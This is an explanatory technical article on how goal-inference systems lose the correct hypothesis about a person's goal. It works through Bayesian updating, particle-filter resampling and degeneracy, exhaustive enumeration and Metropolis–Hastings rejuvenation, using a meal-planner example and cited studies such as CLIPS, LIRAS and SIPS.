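# Premature collapse of hypotheses in agents that infer human goals

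## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and how the right one gets lost

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A shop assistant does this when a customer checks one price tag after another. Household robots and chat assistants have to do it too, because people seldom spell out everything they want. Goal-inference software usually keeps several guesses and adjusts the weight of each as evidence arrives. Premature collapse occurs when the software drops a guess too early and can't return to it when later evidence supports it.

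An assistant needs several guesses about a person's goal because the same behaviour can have several causes. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) describes a robot that helps an elderly person keep to a daily medication routine. At a check-in, the person hesitates slightly and says nothing about the medicine. They may think they already took it, they may have forgotten it, or they may not want to talk about it. The robot keeps all three interpretations, each with a confidence value, and asks a careful question. Gena offers this as an illustration and reports no trial of it. A goal hypothesis is likewise one possible account of what the person wants, and the assistant gives it some weight.

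### Bayes' rule in a meal planner

Suppose an assistant that plans a user's dinners has three hypotheses about the user's goal: cheap meals (weight 0.50), quick meals (0.40) or low-salt meals (0.10). These starting weights are the prior. The user then picks a cheap dinner. The likelihood of that choice under a given hypothesis is how probable the choice would be if the hypothesis were true. Here it is 0.6 under cheap, 0.3 under quick and 0.2 under low-salt. The three likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is calculated assuming a different goal.

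Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the weight after the evidence:

P(goal | choice) = P(choice | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(choice)

P(choice) is the sum of the products for all the hypotheses, and dividing each product by it makes the new weights add up to one. For the first cheap dinner, the products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.02, which sum to 0.44. The fourth column below shows the weights after this dinner, and the fifth shows them after four more cheap dinners, calculated the same way.

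| Goal hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cheap choice | After one cheap choice | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.975 |
| quick | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| low-salt | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.0008 |

No single dinner was strong evidence, but each one tripled the odds of cheap over low-salt, so the odds rose from 5 to 1 before the first dinner to 1,215 to 1 after the fifth.

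Some weeks later the user's choices change, and each new dinner is three times as probable under low-salt as under cheap. The user may have wanted less salt all along and bought cheap food in a tight month, or may have new instructions from a doctor. In principle the planner recovers in either case. Five of the new dinners cancel the five old ones and bring the odds back to 5 to 1 in favour of cheap, and two more put low-salt ahead by 9 to 5. But seven dinners are enough only if low-salt is still on the list with a weight above zero, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, and a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the user chooses.

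### Where the likelihoods come from

The 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 above are stipulations. A real system computes such numbers from a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the noisy-choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under the goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the actions the person could have taken gives a probability. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses what serves the goal. If the menu has two dinners and one is better by one unit of value, the user picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, and about 95 per cent of the time at β = 3.

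β therefore also sets how much an assistant reads into one choice. At β = 1 a dinner that fits a hypothesis badly is still a 27 per cent event, and the hypothesis loses little by it. At β = 3 it is a 5 per cent event, and a couple of them will nearly finish the hypothesis off.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this formula to demonstrations, comparisons between two options, a shove that corrects a robot's arm, and even switching the robot off. In each case the person picks from a set of options, and the robot updates on what they picked. The paper also points out that the set of options is often implicit, and the robot may get it wrong. For example, if the corner shop had only cheap dinners left, a cheap purchase is almost no evidence of what the buyer wanted.

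*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also criticises the formula. It lists the formula's attractions, including that it can be derived from the effort thinking takes, but calls for richer models of limited rationality because noise is only one of the ways people fall short of the best choice. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning from human feedback still use one fixed β for the overall noisiness of that feedback.

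CLIPS, an assistant that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) present in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, uses this arithmetic. In one of its test worlds, a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and may say something as vague as "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. CLIPS starts with equal weight on every gem, then multiplies each gem's weight by the probability of each move and utterance if that gem were the goal. It also keeps a probability distribution over β, starting from a prior. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost under each goal times that goal's weight, summed over all goals.

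### What counts as premature collapse

That weighted sum shows what it means for a hypothesis to have influence. If we set aside the quick hypothesis, the planner might have to choose between a cheap, salty dinner and an expensive, low-salt one. At odds of 1,215 to 1 against the low-salt hypothesis, the planner would choose the low-salt dinner only if the salty one would harm a salt-restricted user some 1,200 times as much as the expensive one would harm a thrifty user. The low-salt hypothesis is still on the list, but it would change almost no ordinary decision.

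Premature collapse means that a hypothesis loses all practical influence even though it would remain plausible under the posterior that a sound model with a wide prior would produce from the same evidence. A model is sound if its likelihoods match how the person actually chooses. A prior is wide if it gives some weight to every goal the person might have.

High confidence can be justified. If the five cheap dinners were separate decisions and the likelihoods in the table are right, the planner should assign 0.975 to cheap, and one that still treated salt as a serious concern would be a worse planner. After only the first cheap dinner, however, the benchmark probability of low-salt is still 0.045, about one in 22. A planner that deletes low-salt at that point rules out a goal that is worth asking about if the user might have high blood pressure. How improbable a goal must be before it can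 be dropped depends on the stakes, so no single cut-off suits every assistant.

Nobody can compute the benchmark in full outside small test worlds. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, came close with a game in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks. They calculated the exact posterior over every valid word, between 145 and 807 of them depending on the puzzle, and compared it with methods that track as few as two candidates. The comparison shows what a small sample loses, but it can't reveal a bad model of human choice because the exact calculation and their sampling method use the same one.

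Two similar terms mean something else. In text generation, "mode collapse" means that outputs are more alike than the target texts, as in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). In latent-variable models, "posterior collapse" means that the posterior equals its prior, as in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, 2023). The term "early posterior collapse" is much closer to the present topic. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Clarification Is Not Correction* to describe chat assistants that settle on one reading of a request before the user has cleared up the ambiguity.

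### Four routes

Sampling can drop a hypothesis, the assistant can rate it too low by reading too much into the evidence, or the list of candidates may never have included it. The assistant can also discount a hypothesis correctly and then need it after the goal changes. These problems need different fixes, so it matters which one occurred.

Sampling can lose hypotheses because computing power is limited. When there are too many possible goals to score them all, an assistant may use a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a limited set of weighted samples and regularly redraws them in proportion to weight. In the block game, someone puts the letter i on top of n and k, which suggests "pink". Then they put a t on top of the p, a wasteful move for anyone spelling "pink". The weight of "pink" falls, and the next redraw reasonably removes it. But a redraw can also remove a hypothesis that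 should have been kept. With a weight of 0.045, low-salt may easily get no place among ten samples.

A planner can also lose the right goal by over-reading evidence, even if it doesn't use sampling. Suppose the user bought all five cheap dinners on one shopping trip, the week before payday. That is closer to one decision than to five, so the probability of the low-salt goal should stay near 0.045. A planner that counts five separate choices puts it at 0.0008, more than fifty times too low, and then needs seven contrary dinners before it favours low-salt, when three should have been enough.

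Setting β too high has a similar effect, because the agent then treats every choice as more deliberate than it was. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both experiments and theory, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps. Some behaviour is only weak evidence of what a person wants. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test of personalised assistants from social-media histories and found that nearly 64 per cent of recorded events were posts the user had skipped. A skip can mean dislike, hurry or distraction, so they did not infer a preference from any single skip.

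The right goal can also be lost because it was never among the planner's hypotheses. Suppose the user mainly wants dinners that freeze well. The planner has no such hypothesis, but its three weights must still add up to one, so they will drift towards whichever wrong goal best fits the user's behaviour. The weight on cheap might reach 0.975 this way as well. In a sense, the collapse happened before the first observation, when the prior gave the true goal a weight of zero, which is why the benchmark calls for a wide prior. Much of the field has this problem. Zhi-Xuan and Kang's group note that computational models of human goal inference have mostly assumed a small, fixed set of goals.

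A changed goal is hard to fit into the definition, because the assistant may have done nothing wrong at the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the mechanism. In the experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and were asked at various points where the dot was heading. In some trials the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it. The gap was a shortcut to B, so the detour was evidence for A. When the dot then turned towards B, the viewers switched to B. A model that assumed a single fixed goal kept favouring A, because all the old evidence against B still counted in full, while a model that allowed the goal to change switched as the viewers did.

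Over all 99 animations, the fixed-goal model's estimates correlated with the viewers' at 0.82 and the goal-switching model's at 0.97. That gap shouldn't be given too much weight, because a crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move scored 0.96, since all the models agreed in most trials. The experimenters had also laid out each path for one destination from the start, so the dots that turned to B had never been going to A. The goal-switching model had misread a detour, and it recovered by allowing for a change of goal. The later evidence alone may not show whether an agent changed its mind or was misread early on.

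Suppose the meal planner allows a 5 per cent chance, between one dinner and the next, that the user picks a new goal according to the original weights. Five cheap dinners then leave low-salt at about 0.003 instead of 0.0008, and before every new dinner its weight is at least 0.005, however long the run of cheap ones. Measured against a benchmark that allows for goal changes, a fixed-goal planner does collapse prematurely, and a little more with each dinner. Many systems still assume a fixed goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people always act rationally, make no mistakes and never change the task, and leaves goal changes for future work.

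### Why long interactions make it worse

Without that floor, recovery takes longer as the history grows. After five cheap dinners, the fixed-goal planner needs seven contrary ones to recover, and after twenty it needs 22. Someone who cooks from the plan on weekdays would get the wrong food for more than four weeks.

Errors also build on one another. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the record of a long task comes to mix evidence about past states with the agent's own intermediate judgments, until it is hard to tell which inferences still have support. For the planner, that record would be a month of shopping lists and saved recipes, all based on the assumption that the goal is "cheap".

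People's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a planned experience and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before and after the experience. In 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If events were independent, a person who went through six of them would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one such shift. Participants chose preferences they expected to be affected, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower. Even so, an assistant that talks to the same person for a year will probably have outdated information about some of their preferences.

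*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested how well models perform when simulated users reveal a detail late, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. After six such changes, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent, and in further tests on those problems accuracy kept falling as the number of changes grew. The effect on coding varied more between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86 to 84 per cent, while GPT 5.1 fell from 72 to zero, largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls. A drop in accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence of a lost hypothesis, since a model can fail a long conversation even when it still has the right goal.

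## How a small sample of hypotheses loses members

A computer can update the meal planner's three weights exactly. Real goals are harder to list, because a person may care about price, salt, cooking time, cuisine and what the children will eat, and every combination is a separate hypothesis. A particle filter tracks only a small random sample of these hypotheses. Any goal outside the sample has a weight of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

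### One pass through the filter

Doucet and Johansen (2008), in *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing*, show that nearly all particle filters are versions of one loop. For a meal planner with 20 particles, it runs like this:

1. Draw 20 goals at random from the prior. A typical draw contains 10 copies of cheap, 8 of quick and 2 of low-salt, all with equal weight.
2. Extend each particle with a guess about whatever may have changed since the last dinner, such as what is left in the user's fridge. The goal carries over as it was.
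3. Reweight the particles when the user picks a dinner. The planner multiplies each weight by the probability of that choice under the particle's goal, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Measure how even the weights are, using the effective sample size (ESS), where w₁ to w₂₀ are the rescaled weights: ESS = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₀²).
5. Resample if the ESS is below a threshold, typically half the number of particles. The planner draws 20 new particles from the old ones, with chances equal to their weights, and gives the new ones equal weight. Then it returns to step 2.

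The ESS is 20 when all 20 particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle holds all the weight. After one cheap dinner, the typical draw above has an ESS of 17.6, so the weighted particles are roughly as useful as 17 or 18 independent samples from the exact posterior. This is well above the threshold of 10, so the planner would not resample yet. The simplest filters skip step 4 and resample after every observation.

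### Uneven weights, then duplicates

Particle filters resample because the weights otherwise become very uneven. Each observation multiplies every weight by a new factor, and small differences compound. Doucet and Johansen ran 1,000 particles without resampling on simulated data about the volatility of an asset's price. By the tenth observation only a few tens of particles had significant weight, and by the fiftieth a single one dominated. In another example, they calculated that a filter would need about 2 × 10²³ particles without resampling, and about 10,000 with it, to reach a fixed level of precision after 1,000 steps. They note that this example is unusually favorable to resampling.

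Resampling evens out the weights by copying particles. A particle with a weight of 0.6 becomes about 12 identical particles with a weight of 0.05 each. This avoids wasting computation on hopeless guesses, but it leaves fewer distinct guesses in the filter. Chopin (2002), in *A sequential particle filter method for static models*, warns that resampling "does not protect from degeneracy" and "artificially conceals impoverishment". The ESS doesn't reflect the loss of distinct guesses, because 20 equally weighted copies of one goal still give an ESS of 20.

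Doucet and Johansen concede that a particle with a low weight now could have a high weight one step later, so resampling could be wasteful. It can do much more harm when an assistant is inferring a goal, because it may delete the last particle with the right goal.

### How the planner loses low-salt

The low-salt hypothesis can be missing from the start. Each of the 20 initial draws misses it with probability 0.9, so the chance that all of them miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

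Even if the initial sample includes low-salt, resampling can remove it. Suppose the planner resamples after the first cheap dinner, when low-salt has its correct weight of 0.045. Each of the 20 new draws misses it with probability 0.955, so all 20 miss it about 39 per cent of the time. Across all possible initial draws, the planner has lost low-salt after a single dinner in a little under half of runs. This is premature collapse in the strict sense, because low-salt is still plausible under the exact posterior.

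Exact Bayesian inference can recover from here after only three dinners of contrary evidence. A particle filter with no copy of the low-salt hypothesis never recovers, even after three hundred, because it only reweights and copies hypotheses already in its sample.

If the planner waits for the ESS to drop before resampling, whether low-salt survives depends on small chance differences in the initial draw. With 10 cheap particles in that draw, a run of cheap dinners pushes the ESS towards 10 but never below it, so the planner never resamples and low-salt survives. If the draw instead has 9 cheap, 9 quick and 2 low-salt particles, the ESS falls to 9.6 after the fifth cheap dinner. By then low-salt's weight is about 0.0009, and resampling deletes it 98 per cent of the time.

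The order of the evidence also matters, unlike in exact Bayesian inference. If the user had picked the low-salt dinners first and the cheap ones later, the low-salt hypothesis would have had plenty of copies when the cheap dinners arrived. Chopin found that a filter may perform very poorly when the data arrive in an unlucky order, and recommends shuffling them. An assistant can't do this as a statistician with a finished dataset can, because it has to suggest tonight's dinner before it learns about tomorrow's.

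### What better resampling can and can't fix

The lottery in step 5, multinomial resampling, adds more randomness than necessary. Residual resampling gives a particle with an expected 13.6 copies 13 for certain, and uses a lottery only for the leftover places. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end along a line and places 20 evenly spaced markers on it, starting from a random point. Each particle gets one copy for every marker that falls within its segment. Stratified resampling instead divides the line into 20 equal parts and places one marker at a random point in each.

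These schemes make a real difference to the planner at first. The table shows the chance that resampling deletes low-salt when low-salt holds its exact weight. These chances apply if the planner merges identical particles into one with their combined weight before resampling, as Chopin recommends.

| Scheme | After one cheap dinner (weight 0.045) | After two (0.018) | After five (0.0008) |
|---|---|---|---|
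| Multinomial | 39% | 69% | 98% |
| Residual | 30% | 64% | 98% |
| Stratified | 9–30%, depending on position | 64–67% | 98% |
| Systematic | 9% | 64% | 98% |

The advantage disappears because all four schemes are unbiased, meaning that the average number of copies a hypothesis gets equals its weight times the number of particles. After two cheap dinners, the low-salt hypothesis gets 0.36 copies on average. Since it can't have a fraction of a copy, any unbiased scheme that gives the particles equal weights afterwards can keep it at most 36 per cent of the time.

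In theory, no resampling scheme is clearly best overall. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* proves that residual and stratified resampling have lower variance than multinomial resampling for every set of weights. Systematic resampling has no such guarantee, though people often prefer it because it is the simplest to program. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites a counter-example in which systematic resampling fails to converge in one technical sense. According to *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024), multinomial resampling can, in edge cases, merge fewer family lines than stratified or systematic resampling. Residual, stratified and systematic resampling are all sensible defaults for a goal-inference filter, but the choice matters much less than the number of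 particles.

A more useful change is to stop making copies. When the possible values form a finite list, a discrete particle filter keeps distinct hypotheses and lets their weights differ. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Switching State-Space Models* (2010) explains that such a filter explores the list deterministically instead of by random draws, and cites earlier comparisons in which it outperformed other particle filters, sometimes by a factor of ten. *A Bayesian framework for genome-wide inference of DNA methylation levels* (2022) uses the same kind of resampling in genetics, and prunes only when there are more hypotheses than places. With 20 places, the meal planner would never delete any of three goals, but it would still have to drop most of 2,000.

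### Why a fixed goal is the hard case

Particle filters work well on things that move. When a filter tracks a car, the extend step sends each particle to a slightly different position, so identical copies drift apart and new positions keep appearing. Old mistakes also fade, because the car's position an hour ago is poor evidence of where it is now. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) reviews results showing that when a system's distant past has little effect on its present state, the error in estimates of recent states stays bounded however long the filter runs.

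The error in estimating the car's whole route typically grows at least as fast as the square of time, according to *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013). Far enough back along the route, all surviving particles have the same position, inherited from one ancestor. Kantas and colleagues call this "a fundamental weakness of particle methods".

A fixed goal behaves like the car's starting point. The filter draws it once and the extend step copies it unchanged, so the first draw contains every goal the filter will ever consider, and the number of distinct goals can only fall. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (Erol, Li and colleagues, 2013) reports that resampling eventually removes all but one set of values, and that the surviving values "are highly unlikely to be correct". They are unlikely to be correct mainly in large or continuous spaces, where the initial draw probably missed the right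 value. With three goals and 20 particles, the survivor will usually be the goal that the early evidence favoured, which is a milder failure but still permanent.

Repeated resampling can also produce certainty without evidence. Suppose every dinner the user picks is equally probable under all three goals, so the exact posterior never changes, but the planner still resamples after each dinner. The first round copies only about 13 of the 20 particles and drops the rest. It takes about 40 rounds on average for all 20 to descend from one original particle, and the planner is then certain of that particle's goal. That goal is cheap in half of all runs, quick in 40 per cent and low-salt in 10 per cent.

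The figure of 40 comes from Kingman's coalescent, a population-genetics model of family trees. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves that the family trees of particles approach the same model as the number of particles grows, given multinomial resampling and some technical conditions. An ESS threshold would prevent this failure, because the weights stay even and so the planner never resamples. It gives less protection when the evidence is real but weak, because the weights become uneven and each round of resampling eliminates some ancestors. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) notes that the number of distinct ancestors falls rapidly as a run gets longer.

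Gilks and Berzuini (2001) described this problem in *Following a moving target* as a "progressive degeneration" in particle filters. They also proposed a way to restore variety after resampling, which the next section discusses. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) states that degeneracy "necessarily occurs" when a filter simply carries a fixed quantity along in its particles.

A planner that allows for changes of goal can recover a lost hypothesis. In the earlier example, the chance of a new goal was 5 per cent, so about one particle in 20 gets a freshly drawn goal before each dinner. A lost low-salt hypothesis then has a 9.5 per cent chance of reappearing each time, and on average it returns within 11 dinners. But it returns as a single particle and needs supporting evidence to survive the next round.

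### How many particles are enough

If the planner resamples once, using multinomial resampling, it needs 99 particles to keep the chance of deleting the low-salt hypothesis under 1 per cent after one cheap dinner. After five cheap dinners it needs about 5,700, even though there are only three hypotheses.

For larger spaces there is a general result. Importance sampling means drawing samples from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another, which is what steps 1 and 3 do. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about

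exp(D), where D = Σ posterior × log(posterior ÷ prior)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the evidence has moved the posterior from the prior. More informative evidence means a larger D, and the required sample grows exponentially with D. The threshold is fairly sharp. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates bounds showing that the expected error becomes small with well over exp(D) samples, and that the estimate almost always comes out too low with well under exp(D), as long as the log weights don't vary too much.

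If the evidence eventually singles out one goal, and that goal had a prior of p, then D is log(1/p) and the filter needs about 1/p particles. For low-salt, that is 10. If a person's goal consists of 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely either way, then any particular goal has a prior of about one in a million, so the filter needs about a million particles to have a fair chance of including the right one. Each extra preference doubles that number. This is why Erol and colleagues say that the number of particles must grow exponentially with the dimension of the fixed quantity, which here is the number of preferences.

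The formula gives the number of particles needed to estimate averages under the current posterior, but an assistant also needs enough particles to recover if its leading hypothesis turns out to be wrong. After the planner's five cheap dinners, exp(D) is only 1.8, so about two particles would be enough to estimate those averages, because cheap has nearly all the weight. But two particles would almost certainly not include low-salt, which the assistant might need if cheap turned out to be wrong.

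Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied the same growth with weather forecasting in mind, where a model may have millions of variables. They simulated a single update in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, using 316, 17,676 and 100,000 particles respectively. The heaviest particle's share of the weight still moved towards one as the dimension increased. In the Gaussian case they studied most closely, collapse occurs unless the number of particles grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. They add that resampling and diversifying the sample help in small systems but don't fix the problem in large ones.

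Their setting is harsher than the planner's, because every dimension got its own noisy measurement at once, whereas one dinner is weak evidence about a few preferences. Preferences also tend to be correlated, and *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) states the requirement in terms of an effective dimension, which can be smaller than the actual number of dimensions. But weak evidence adds up over a year of dinners, so a long interaction can reach the same point more slowly. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) still cites exponential growth in the number of particles as a reason to look for other methods.

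### Listing every hypothesis instead

If the list of goals is short enough, an assistant can skip sampling and score all of them. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that does this to infer what people in simple animated scenes want and believe. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes a small formal model of it, including the possible goals. A separate routine then lists every combination of goal, reward, action cost and initial belief. After each action the person takes, the routine multiplies the weight of every combination by the probability of that action under that combination. It never resamples, so a hypothesis can become very improbable but can't disappear, and later evidence can make it probable again.

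Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's judgments of the same scenes. In one set a student walks between food trucks, and in another an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. When they kept the formal model but had the language model guess the answers directly, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. This is good evidence for doing the inference explicitly, but the study doesn't compare listing hypotheses with sampling them. It also measures agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about what someone wants.

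Listing every combination takes more computation with each added unknown because the options multiply. Three possible goals and three possible sets of walking costs make nine combinations. If the assistant also has to learn how much the person values each of the three goals on a five-point scale, there are 1,125. For each combination, the LIRAS routine needs the cost of the shortest route to the goal after every action the person could have taken. It stores and reuses these results, which saves a lot of computation. The method also needs discrete options, so a continuous quantity such as a daily salt limit has to be divided into steps.

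Ying and colleagues give no running times and no maximum size, and their gem-collecting puzzles had only four possible goals. As a rough estimate, if finding one route takes a millisecond, the person has five possible actions, and no stored results are reused, processing each observation takes a second with 200 goals and well over an hour with a million. The block game has only a few hundred valid words per puzzle, so they can still all be listed.

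The meal planner only has to compute a likelihood for each goal, without any route-finding. At a microsecond per goal, it could score all the combinations of 20 yes-or-no preferences in about a second after each dinner. With 30 preferences there are over a billion combinations, and scoring them would take about 18 minutes after each dinner.

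## Rejuvenating the set of hypotheses

A planner with billions of possible goals has to sample them, and resampling can only copy goals already in the sample. Rejuvenation changes some of the particles after resampling, so that a goal the filter has lost, or never drew, can enter the sample. A common method is a Metropolis–Hastings step. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), a paper on steering text generation with particle filters, credits this use of it to Gilks and Berzuini.

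### A Metropolis–Hastings move on a goal

Metropolis–Hastings is a rule for making random changes to a sample without pulling it away from the posterior. For a particle that holds the cheap goal, one move goes like this:

1. Propose another goal at random, such as low-salt.
2. Compare how well the two goals explain the whole history. For each goal, the planner multiplies the prior by the probability of every past choice under that goal. It then divides low-salt's result by cheap's, which gives the posterior ratio.
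3. Correct for the proposal. The planner multiplies the ratio by the chance of proposing cheap from low-salt, divided by the chance of proposing low-salt from cheap.
4. Accept or reject. If the result is 1 or more, the particle switches to low-salt. If it is 0.3, the particle switches with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise keeps cheap.

With Q for the proposal probabilities, the chance of acceptance is

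min(1, [P(history | new) × P(new)] ÷ [P(history | old) × P(old)] × Q(old | new) ÷ Q(new | old))

The planner can compare two goals out of a billion this way without scoring the rest, because the sum over all goals in Bayes' rule cancels out.

A sample that already matches the posterior continues to match it. Suppose low-salt is one fifteenth as probable as cheap, and the sample has 1,500 cheap particles and 100 low-salt ones. Half of each group gets a proposal to switch to the other goal. One in fifteen of those 750 cheap particles switches, which makes 50. All 50 of the low-salt particles with a proposal switch too, so the totals don't change. If the sample had no low-salt particles, the only switches at first would be from cheap to low-salt, which would bring low-salt back.

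### When a lost goal returns

How soon the low-salt hypothesis returns depends on the ratio of its posterior probability to that of the cheap hypothesis. This ratio is about 0.0008 after five cheap dinners, and each contrary dinner triples it. The table assumes that all 20 particles hold the cheap hypothesis and that each makes one move, proposing low-salt or quick with equal probability.

| Contrary dinners so far | Posterior ratio, low-salt to cheap | Chance that low-salt returns | Average number of low-salt particles |
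|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 49% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 88% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 6 |
| 7 | 1.8 | almost 100% | 10 |

So low-salt usually returns after four or five contrary dinners, a little before it becomes the leading hypothesis at seven.

The ratio is also 0.067 after the first cheap dinner, because four contrary dinners cancel four of the five cheap ones. A Metropolis–Hastings move evaluates the whole history, so the order of the dinners doesn't matter. The ratio therefore applies to the most common early loss, in which resampling after one dinner deletes low-salt. This happens 39 per cent of the time. If 14 cheap and 6 quick particles survive, one move per particle restores low-salt about 63 per cent of the time, and further moves make its return nearly certain.

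Even with rejuvenation, 20 particles can't represent as many hypotheses at once as 2,000 can. With a posterior weight of 0.0008, low-salt should appear in a sample of 20 less than 2 per cent of the time. Well-run moves preserve that frequency, but they let low-salt return after it has dropped out. They also can't correct a posterior that is wrong. If the five cheap dinners all came from one shopping trip, the moves will reject low-salt on evidence that the planner has counted five times. Tempering addresses that problem by making each observation count for less.

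Because of the correction in step 3, proposing an improbable goal more often doesn't bring it back sooner. Suppose the planner uses the latest dinner to propose low-salt 80 per cent of the time and cheap 20 per cent, whatever goal the particle holds. The correction then divides the chance of accepting a switch from cheap to low-salt by four. At a posterior ratio of 0.067, a cheap particle switches only 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent if the planner proposed both goals equally often.

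Informed proposals help when there are many goals. If 20 particles each proposed one of 2,000 goals at random every round, they would take about a hundred rounds to propose the right goal even once, however well that goal explained the history.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a goal-inference system that uses these moves. SIPS infers both an agent's goal and its plan from its observed actions, so each particle holds a goal and a plan.

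SIPS differs from the noisy-choice model in where it puts people's mistakes. The noisy-choice model assumes that people know what each action is worth and sometimes slip. SIPS assumes that they carry out their plans faithfully but don't plan very far ahead. The modelled agent draws a random search budget, which averages 38 steps of search in the main tests, and looks for a route to its goal. At each step of the search, it picks the next state s to explore with probability

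P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, goal) ÷ γ)

Here f is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

This model can explain a plan that fails. In one test world, an agent moves through a maze of locked doors to collect one of three coloured gems, and each key works once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on a nearby door and then can't open the next one. A model that assumes achievable goals struggles to explain these actions, because the blue gem is now out of reach. In SIPS, a short-sighted search for the blue gem would often produce this mistake.

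When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then multiplies each particle's weight by how closely its predicted state matches the observed one. If the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the number of particles (a quarter in the main tests), SIPS resamples and then rejuvenates. Each particle gets one of two moves:

- **The goal move** proposes a new goal, favouring goals close to the agent's current position. It generates a new plan for that goal from the start of the episode, and accepts or rejects the pair by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed it to bring back goals that resampling had removed and that later evidence supports.
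- **The replanning move** keeps the goal and repairs the plan. It picks a time near the point where the particle's predictions departed from what the agent did, and proposes a new plan from there on. The correction accounts for the chance of picking that time and of proposing the old plan in reverse.

Both moves matter because a particle with the right goal but the wrong plan can lose weight as quickly as one with the wrong goal.

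The trigger would work poorly for the meal planner. Once all 20 particles hold the goal "cheap", every dinner multiplies their weights by the same factor. The effective sample size stays at 20, so the planner never resamples or rejuvenates, whatever the user picks. SIPS is less vulnerable to this because particles with the same goal usually carry different plans, so their weights diverge. A planner whose particles hold only goals would do better to rejuvenate on a fixed schedule, or whenever the latest choices are improbable under every particle.

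### What the SIPS tests measured

The main accuracy tests used 10 particles per goal and no rejuvenation. The table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the right goal first, three quarters of the way through the agent's path. The baseline is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the value of every action under every goal in advance and applies the noisy-choice model. In the last column, the baseline also had access to the test paths beforehand, which no real assistant could have.

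| Test world | Possible goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline shown the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In the gem and intrusion worlds, the ordinary baseline did no better than chance, because its advance calculation never converged. SIPS was also much faster there, taking 0.86 seconds per step in the gem world, compared with 154 for the baseline. These results support the strategy of planning only as far as needed, but they are not evidence for or against rejuvenation.

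The supplement reports another benchmark, which computes a best plan for every goal at every step. It used up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. At the three-quarter mark it ranked the right goal first in every problem, except on imperfect paths in the gem world, where it did so in 83 per cent. Because this benchmark never drops a goal, its results give some support to listing every hypothesis when an assistant has enough computing power.

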